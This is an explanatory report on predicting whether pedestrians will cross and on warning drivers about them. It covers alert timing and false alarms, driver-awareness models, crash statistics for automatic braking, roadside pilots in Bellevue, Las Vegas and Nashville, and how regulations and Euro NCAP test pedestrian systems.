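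Trust was lowest for the two-second alerts, which had the fewest false alarms. Drivers probably felt these alerts came too late to help. The study design cannot show how much false alarms alone would have lowered trust, because each alert time had its own false-alarm rate.

The first analysis suggests that some drivers may have begun to disregard the five-second alerts, because instead of stopping they slowed down until they could tell what the pedestrian would do. The second finds no clear loss of acceptance. Slowing down and watching is arguably the right response to an alert that is wrong four times in five.

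The alerts in these drives came at the planned time, but a real predictor's timing varies from one encounter to the next. In *Examining driving behaviors and trust in an in-vehicle warning system under uncertainty*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied timing errors with 36 drivers at a simulated roundabout. Half of the drivers received warnings with small errors and half with large ones. Trust rose during the experiment in the first group and fell in the second. Large errors also made driving less safe.

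The hazard was probably another car, as in the earlier roundabout experiment in *Evaluation of Infrastructure-based Warning System on Driving Behaviors* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which used a vehicle that merged aggressively. Pedestrians may be a harder case because they can change their minds within a step. If timing errors have the same effect with pedestrians, drivers could lose trust in a system that alerts them anywhere from one to four seconds ahead, even if its crossing predictions were correct.

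### Warning about pedestrians the driver has missed

Most alerts about pedestrians are unnecessary because the driver has already noticed the person. A camera facing the driver can estimate this from the direction of the head or eyes.

Kooij and colleagues built a Bayesian network that predicts whether a pedestrian will stop, and Roth and colleagues added a matching part that predicts whether the driver will brake. It predicts braking if the car and pedestrian are on a collision course, the driver has seen the pedestrian, and the car has reached the distance at which drivers normally give way. The pedestrian counts as seen for the rest of the encounter once the driver's head has pointed within 10° of them, or the driver's eyes within 4°.

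The network then forecasts a range of positions for the car and the pedestrian and adds up the probability that they overlap. If the driver has seen the pedestrian, the forecast includes braking, so the collision risk drops and the system can stay silent.

The researchers staged 93 encounters on empty public roads with four trained drivers and four pedestrians. The cars drove at about 20 km/h, and the researchers told the drivers either to watch the pedestrian or to look away. To simulate collisions, they had the car stop in time, then replaced the recorded braking with constant speed.

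In one encounter, the driver had seen the pedestrian and braked. Looking 1.5 s ahead, a constant-speed forecast gave a collision risk of 66%, and a model that switched between driving and braking gave 56%. A network that took the driver's awareness into account stayed below 10%. In a staged collision, the network's estimate rose above 18%, so any alert threshold between 10% and 18% would have separated the two encounters. No threshold would have separated them for either of the other models.

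Results were weaker across all encounters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the network with driver awareness detected 27% of collisions 1.5 s ahead, compared with 18% for the version that considered only the pedestrian's awareness. All the versions that used context detected nearly every collision up to 0.75 s ahead, but only about 10% at 2 s. By the earlier formula, the warning process must start about 2.2 s before the collision for a driver to stop from 20 km/h (0.3 s of system delay, 1.5 s of reaction time and 0.4 s of braking). At this false-positive rate, the system would therefore miss most collisions if it had to warn drivers early enough for a full stop.

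Tracking the driver's eyes was no better than tracking the head for forecasting collisions, although it gave more certainty about when the driver had seen the pedestrian. Roth and colleagues expect gaze to be more useful on busy streets with several people to look at. A system based on head direction would be cheaper, and estimating that direction with a camera worked as well as using a tracker attached to the driver's head.

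Accounting for driver awareness would greatly reduce the number of alerts in the example street. If drivers have noticed nine in ten pedestrians, both those who cross and those who don't, a perfect driver monitor would reduce the 57 alerts to about 6. The share of correct alerts would still be one in eight, but almost all the remaining alerts would be for pedestrians the driver had not noticed. If the monitor were wrong 10% of the time, there would be about 10 alerts, and the system would wrongly suppress one in ten alerts for unnoticed pedestrians.

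The dangerous mistake is concluding that a driver has seen the pedestrian when they have not, which the network did in some of the encounters where drivers had been told to look away. A driver can also look straight at someone without noticing them, or glance once and then turn to a phone. A safer system would stop counting a glance after a second or two, and would give the alert regardless of any glance if the car had not slowed by the time it should have.

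### Sound, vibration, display or gentle slowing

Sound is well suited to urgent alerts because it reaches drivers wherever they are looking. It can come from the pedestrian's side of the car, as in the experiment by Large and colleagues, but it cannot point to one person in a crowd. It also has to stand out from the noise in the car, and Lees and Lee cite a recommendation of 10 to 15 decibels above that noise.

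A head-up display projects an icon into the driver's view of the road. Adding an icon to the alert sound raised drivers' confidence in the system from 6.2 to 6.7 out of 10. It did not help them find the pedestrian sooner, and it made them brake earlier only with the five-second alert. The icon was a general warning symbol that did not mark the pedestrian's position. A marker displayed over the pedestrian might work better, but a driver looking down at a phone would miss either one.

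Passengers don't feel vibration in the driver's seat, so they don't notice false alarms. The 2024 study of false alarms compared a display combined with sound, with vibration, and with both. It reports that alerts made more drivers stop, and made them stop further from the pedestrian. It describes these effects as significant, but the p-values in its analysis of variance are all above the usual limit of 0.05, so it cannot establish which combination works best.

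In another simulator study, Nassereddine, Santiago-Chapparo and Noyce (2020) found that drivers with an in-vehicle warning noticed pedestrians and cyclists about 7.6 metres earlier. They slowed by an average of 8 km/h in about 73% of the events with a warning and did not slow in those without one. Where the warning came on made no significant difference.

The car can also slow down gently while the driver reacts. Suppose a car at 50 km/h slows at 1 m/s², much less than ordinary braking for a red light, during the 1.5 s the driver takes to respond. It then stops about 4 metres shorter. Without the early slowdown, a car that needed those 4 metres would hit the pedestrian at 27 km/h. A mistaken slowdown reduces the car's speed by only about 5 km/h, but frequent ones would be more intrusive than an icon and would also affect the drivers behind.

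### Mild cues for weak evidence

A system can show a mild cue, such as an icon, when the predicted probability of crossing passes a low threshold, and sound an alarm only when it passes a high one.

With the estimates for PedFormer, a system that shows an icon as a mild cue at a false-positive rate of 5% and adds a sound at 1% would give drivers about 57 icons per 1,000 pedestrians, 15 of them followed by a sound. The icon would appear for about 7 of the 10 crossers, and the sound would follow for 5 of those 7. A system with only the sound would give drivers no cue for the other 2.

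Carmakers and suppliers have designed staged warnings of this kind, but they base them mainly on time to collision. Large and colleagues describe a Daimler system that warns at 4.0, 2.6 and 1.6 s before a collision, then brakes at 1.1 s. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react can just stop after the second warning. The third warning leaves that driver 0.1 s to brake, so it mainly helps drivers whom an earlier warning has prepared to brake.

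A warning design from the European research project PROSPECT has two stages. The early warning depends only on whether the paths of the car and the pedestrian cross, not on their speeds, so it is unavoidably vague. The second warning is a sound and an image at 1.8 s.

The objection to early mild cues is that drivers learn to ignore them. If 50 of 57 icons are about people who stay on the pavement, the icon mostly means that there are pedestrians on the street, which the driver already knows. Drivers could also start to ignore the urgent alarm if they treat both as the same unreliable system. In the Lees and Lee experiment, drivers braked more weakly after random alarms, and in the 2024 study, some drivers ignored alerts. Both findings support the objection.

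Some evidence also supports mild cues. Lees and Lee found that unneeded alarms with a visible cause strengthened later responses, and drivers in the high-street experiment trusted four-second alerts the most even though 60% of them were false. Wersing and others at Delft University of Technology and the Honda Research Institute Europe designed a vibration signal that indicates the uncertainty in a detected object's position. In a simulator, drivers performed better when given this uncertain information than with a more conservative design.

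*In-vehicle multimodal alerts near active highway-rail grade crossings* reports a simulator test of three alert stages with 51 drivers approaching a railway crossing: a preliminary alert, an alert to slow down and an alert to stop. The slow-down and stop alerts each reduced approach speed compared with no alert. But a railway crossing stays in one place, so early alerts about it are far more reliable than early alerts about a pedestrian, who may turn away.

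Together, the experiments favour a mild cue if it points to the person who caused it, so that the driver can see why it appeared. The experiments are weaker evidence against the objection, because drivers may take weeks to start ignoring an icon, but the high-street experiment took each driver only about an hour and a half and the drive in the Lees and Lee experiment lasted only 27 minutes. Large and colleagues warn against applying their preferred alert times directly, because their drivers met many hazards in quick succession and a real system would intervene only occasionally.

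## What pedestrian warnings have achieved in use

Almost every pedestrian safety system now on the road reacts to where a person already is. A sensor detects somebody in the car's path or in a crosswalk, and the car brakes, a light comes on or a traffic signal changes. A crossing predictor would act earlier, while the person is still on the sidewalk. The available crash statistics come from reactive systems, so they are the baseline that a predictive alert has to beat.

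### Automatic braking in crash statistics

In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, compared cars that brake automatically for pedestrians with cars of the same models that don't. The equipped cars had 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes in police records, and 29 to 30% fewer in which someone was hurt. The ranges come from two calculations. One counted crashes per insured car. The other compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect, in case owners of equipped cars drive more or less than others.

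Other estimates vary widely. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, found that Subaru cars with the company's braking system had 35% fewer claims that likely involved pedestrians. Insurance records often don't state whom a car hit, so the institute counted injury claims without a claim for vehicle damage. In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the US government, reported a reduction of only 9%. Its figure covers cyclists as well as pedestrians, and many early systems did not detect cyclists, which may explain part of the gap.

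Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads after dark, on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the equipped car was turning. In night-time track tests that IIHS published in 2025, two of three cars hit an adult dummy in most runs, and one of the two did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing.

The result for fast roads fits the earlier timing calculation. To stop from 80 km/h, an automatic system must detect the danger about 2.0 s before the collision. If the car's path is 3 metres from the kerb, that is almost as soon as the pedestrian starts to cross. Prediction could help most on these roads, but PedFormer and the older network tested with it both scored worst when the car was moving fastest.

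Cars with automatic braking usually warn the driver as well, and these statistics do not separate the warning's effect on crashes from the braking's.

*ADAS Technology Can Protect Pedestrians and Cyclists from Big Trucks* (Walford, 2026) describes a study that assessed collision warnings and emergency braking separately. Researchers from Daimler Truck, the inspection company DEKRA and an accident research institute in Dresden examined 75 crashes between heavy trucks and people on foot, bicycles or motorcycles. They judged that a collision warning could have helped in 94% of the pedestrian cases and emergency braking in all of them. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers reviewed the crashes afterward and considered only whether a system might have prevented them or made them less severe. Every crash killed or seriously injured someone, so the study includes no harmless encounters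 in which a warning would have been a false alarm.

### Cars that slow before anyone steps out

A few functions in ordinary cars act before a pedestrian enters the road. Toyota fits recent models with Proactive Driving Assist, which it says anticipates risks such as a pedestrian crossing or running into the road. The car then brakes or steers gently to keep its distance from people, bicycles and parked cars. Toyota presents this function as separate from emergency braking.

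Slowing early reduces how much warning a driver needs. A car needs 39 metres to stop after an alert at 50 km/h, but 29 metres at 40 km/h. A car that slows a little for everyone near the edge of the road also doesn't need to predict who will cross, which is the hardest part of the prediction problem. The drawback is slower driving, and on a busy shopping street the car might slow almost constantly.

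Cicchino's study covers cars sold before Toyota introduced the function, so early slowing contributed nothing to the reductions it found.

### Warnings on buses and in connected cars

One of the few field trials that counted pedestrian alerts took place on transit buses. In *Active Safety Collision Warning Pilot in Washington State* (2017), Spears, Lutin and colleagues equipped 38 buses with cameras that detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles on a collision course. On some buses, the system recorded warnings without alerting the driver. Compared with those buses, the ones whose drivers received the warnings had 43% fewer pedestrian warnings per 1,000 miles and 72% fewer warnings about vehicles ahead.

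The most likely explanation is that drivers learned to keep more distance to avoid setting off warnings, though differences between routes could account for part of the gap. The count measures close approaches rather than collisions, and 38 buses driving for a few months provide far too little data to detect a change in pedestrian crashes. Transit agencies continue to buy such equipment. CivicIQ, a website that tracks public contracts, lists a purchase of up to $5.6 million to equip one transit fleet over about three years.

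Connected-vehicle pilots in New York and Tampa sent warnings from roadside detectors to cars by radio. New York's system reported people in crosswalks at traffic lights, and Tampa's covered a crosswalk near the county courthouse. Both tested whether a warning about a detected pedestrian could reach a driver, but neither tested whether a system could predict a crossing. New York equipped about 3,000 vehicles, well under 1% of those registered in the city, so an equipped car rarely encountered a pedestrian at an equipped crossing.

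A phone app can warn drivers without special equipment in the car. The City of Bellevue, in *Want to test a crosswalk safety app?* (2026), recruited drivers for an October 2026 test of an app that alerts them when pedestrians are entering crosswalks. An alert sent at the pedestrian's first step comes late for a driver in the lane nearest the kerb. A driver at 50 km/h needs 2.8 s to stop, and a pedestrian walks 3.9 metres in that time, so the driver can stop in time only if the car's path is at least 3.9 metres from the kerb. Any delay in the phone network increases this distance.

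### Counting a roadside detector's mistakes

Bellevue, a city near Seattle, has also published error counts for a roadside LiDAR system. Two sensors at a busy intersection detected people still in the crosswalk when their signal time ran out. The traffic controller then kept the conflicting cars waiting for up to five more seconds. City staff compared the system's detections with video in two rounds. The table totals the city's results for three crosswalks.

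| | July 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk-hours of video | 9 | 6 |
| Pedestrians detected | 288 | 171 |
| Pedestrians missed | 4 | 13 |
| Detections with nobody in the crosswalk | 33 | 26 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 7% |
| Precision | 90% | 87% |

The system only had to detect people already in a marked area, which is much easier than predicting a crossing. Even so, more than one in ten detections were wrong, or about four wrong detections an hour at each crosswalk. The system also missed people at the edge of the crosswalk and people with scooters or pushchairs.

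The false detections did little harm in Bellevue because most came when pedestrians would have had the walk signal anyway. In the January count, none held up traffic for an empty crosswalk. If the detector had triggered an alert in every approaching car, each false detection could have caused a false alarm.

The city removed much of the need for the system by taking the simpler step of lengthening its standard walking times in October 2023, between the two counts. Situations that needed an extension fell from about 11 to 3 per crosswalk-hour, although the number of pedestrians per hour was almost the same.

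The city evaluated the extension by its detection errors and its effect on traffic, not by near-collisions, which it did measure for cheaper changes. Giving pedestrians a head start over turning cars at traffic lights cut conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians by 42%, and more visible crosswalk markings cut them by 56%. At another intersection, signal changes costing $10,000 cut the most serious conflicts by 60%.

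Nashville also got a large effect from conventional equipment. ITS America (2025), a trade association for transport technology, reports that the city's transport department used LiDAR to count people crossing outside the crosswalk at an intersection on Clarksville Pike with at least ten near-misses a day. The city then installed a beacon that stops traffic for pedestrians and made the signals respond faster to them, which cut crossing outside the crosswalk by 80% in the monitored area.

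### Two projects in Las Vegas

The claim that AI at Las Vegas crosswalks detects body language and eye contact comes from Lalita Chemello's article for Jalopnik, a car website. According to Chemello, a system active at 16 intersections since mid-August 2026 judges from body movements and facial expressions whether someone wants to cross, then lights them up. The city and its suppliers describe two separate projects, and neither matches this account.

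| | Smart signals | Lit crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 16 intersections and one mid-block crossing around Fremont Street | First Street and Ogden Avenue |
| What the cameras detect | People waiting at and walking in marked crosswalks | People approaching and walking in the crosswalk |
| What the system does | Adjusts traffic lights and flashing beacons | Shines a moving light on each person |
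| Warning inside the car | None | None |

The smart signals depend on a federal grant of $1.4 million. *AI Powered Pedestrian Detection Systems SMART Grant*, by Parametrix, the consultancy that helped the city win the money, describes software that adjusts signal timing to the number and speed of pedestrians. The existing lights run on a fixed schedule, according to a letter of support from Rep. Titus's office. The mayor, Shelley Berkley, told the television station KTNV that the sensors would count the people waiting and give them longer to cross. She confirmed that the sensors could also detect jaywalkers.

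In March 2024, the City of Las Vegas expected to have the system running in early 2025 (*City To Test New Safety Technology*, 2024). When KTNV later reported that the council was moving ahead with the pilot, the city gave no installation date.

The lit crosswalk is a different product, SecurOS Soffit, from the video company Intelligent Security Systems (ISS). ISS announced the city's first trial of the technology, at one site, in *Las Vegas pilots SecurOS® Soffit to enhance pedestrian safety* (August 2026). The product's datasheet, ISS's *SecurOS® Soffit* (2023), lists a camera that identifies and tracks pedestrians' positions and a lamp that follows them, but no function that analyses pose, faces or gaze.

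Chemello probably merged the two projects. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Million-dollar AI project coming to streets of downtown Las Vegas* places the 16 signals between Ogden and Carson avenues, so the lit crosswalk is on the edge of the same area.

Both systems still predict intention crudely, by treating anyone who waits at or approaches a crosswalk as someone who will use it. A wrong prediction wastes a few seconds of signal time or lights up someone who is only passing, but driver alerts based on the same evidence would give a false alarm for each such person.

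### What the lit crosswalk can do for a driver

Soffit lights the crosswalk continuously with at least 45 lux (a measure of light falling on a surface) and raises this to at least 60 lux for a pedestrian. At those minimums, the pedestrian gets only a third more light than the empty crosswalk, so the light's movement or pulsing may matter more to a driver than its brightness. The lamp covers up to 15 metres, or about four lanes.

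The light helps only if it comes on early enough. By the earlier timing calculation, a driver at 50 km/h whose path is 3 metres from the kerb can stop only if the system responds when the person is still about a metre short of the kerb. ISS states that the system detects people as they approach, so it could plausibly respond in time without predicting whether they will cross.

### Dublin, Kodiak and Nashville

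Dublin, Ohio, installed the system before Las Vegas did, at a crossing on Brand Road where residents had complained about poor visibility at night and fast cars. In January 2026 Traffic Technology Today quoted Marc Dilsaver, the city's transportation programme manager, as saying that more drivers were yielding to pedestrians. Dilsaver gave no counts from before or after the installation. Kodiak, Alaska, also has the system, and the state's transport department described it as a test. Ryan Anderson of the department hoped it "could become one more way" to make roads safer, as AASHTO Journal reported in *Alaska DOT&PF Starts Smart Pedestrian Lighting Project*.

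Nashville began a 60-day trial of Soffit in late November 2026 at Lafayette and Claiborne streets. Three pedestrians had died on Lafayette Street within a year, and at least 31 had died in the city since January, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Tests AI Crosswalk Lights on Lafayette Street After Three Pedestrian Deaths* (2026). The transport department will report to the city council after the trial. The Nashville Focal also reported that residents and workers already see an improvement, but these are impressions from the first days.

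A 60-day trial at one intersection cannot show whether the light saves lives. Even if all three deaths on Lafayette Street had happened at this intersection, the expected number in 60 days would be about 0.5, so no deaths would be the most likely result with or without the light. The city could learn more by filming how often drivers yield after dark, with the tracking light on some nights and off on others.

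Nashville has also tried a simpler light that illuminates the whole crosswalk when someone presses a button or a detector triggers it. Its developer, Baker, a former employee of the city's transport department, told NewsChannel 5 that two pilot sites had been running for about eight months. Comparing it with the system that tracks each person would show whether the tracking adds any benefit.

### The case against lighting up pedestrians

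Chemello argues that the light does not address the main causes of pedestrian deaths, which include speed, alcohol, distraction and road design. A driver has to be looking at the road to notice a lit pedestrian, and Soffit produces no sound and no signal in the car. Chemello favours measures that separate people from cars, such as refuge islands, barriers and raised crossings, which the US highway administration and IIHS recommend.

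The argument about distraction is sound, and it applies to every roadside sign. The objection to lighting in general is weaker. Chemello cites IIHS figures for 2024 in which 73% of pedestrian deaths happened between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and acknowledges that IIHS considers better illumination useful. *Creating a Safe System for Pedestrians at Night* (Lord, 2026) reports that guidance on night-time safety also includes lighting. It is still unclear whether a lamp that follows people works better than one that stays on.

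Chemello also asks what ISS does with its video, since the company sells facial recognition as a separate product. ISS did not reply to Chemello. A representative for the Nashville system told The Nashville Focal that it does not use AI to record people and has no facial or number-plate recognition.

### A roadside system that would predict

InfraShield, a system meant to predict road users' movements, is still at an early stage. The University of California, Los Angeles, announced the three-year project in December 2026 in *Stopping road collisions before they happen*, with $5.7 million from the US highway administration. Jiaqi Ma's team plans to combine cameras, radar and other roadside sensors, predict where road users will go, and warn drivers and pedestrians through roadside signals, phones or connected cars. The first tests will take place on a closed course in Northern California.

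The team aims to reduce collisions by 10 to 25%. The top of that range is close to what Cicchino measured for automatic braking, which needs no roadside equipment. A roadside system adds to that benefit only if it prevents crashes that cars with automatic braking still have, such as those where a parked van hides the pedestrian.

### What the rules and ratings test

The main US rule on pedestrian warnings is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024. As adopted, it requires that, from September 2029, new cars and light trucks warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, in daylight and in the dark. In track tests, the vehicle must stop without touching the pedestrian dummy. A carmakers' association challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025.

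The European Union has required automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists on new car models since July 2024 and on all new cars since July 2026. UN Regulation No. 152, which sets the technical requirements for pedestrian braking in the EU and many other countries, requires a collision warning no later than the start of emergency braking. In a hard stop from 50 km/h, braking starts about one second before the collision, so a carmaker can meet the rule with a warning that comes too late for a driver who takes 1.5 s to react.

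Euro NCAP, the European consumer organisation that gives new cars star ratings, reorganised its tests in 2026 into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Its pedestrian tests include adults who walk or run across the road and a child who runs out from behind parked cars. It also gives credit for cameras that monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

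None of these rules or ratings requires a car to predict a crossing. In the crossing tests, a machine pulls a dummy towards the car's path at a steady speed, so a system can pass by assuming the dummy will keep moving in a straight line. The dummy doesn't glance at the car, shift its weight or change course. The test with the hidden child doesn't measure prediction either, because the car's camera cannot detect the child before it emerges.

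FMVSS No. 127 includes two checks for unnecessary braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate or passes between two parked cars. Neither involves a person who walks up to the kerb and stops. A carmaker that added a crossing predictor would therefore get no credit for correct early warnings, and the tests would not reveal its false alarms. A useful test would have the dummy approach the kerb many times, stopping on some runs and continuing on others, and would count both timely alerts and alerts about a dummy that stayed on the pavement.
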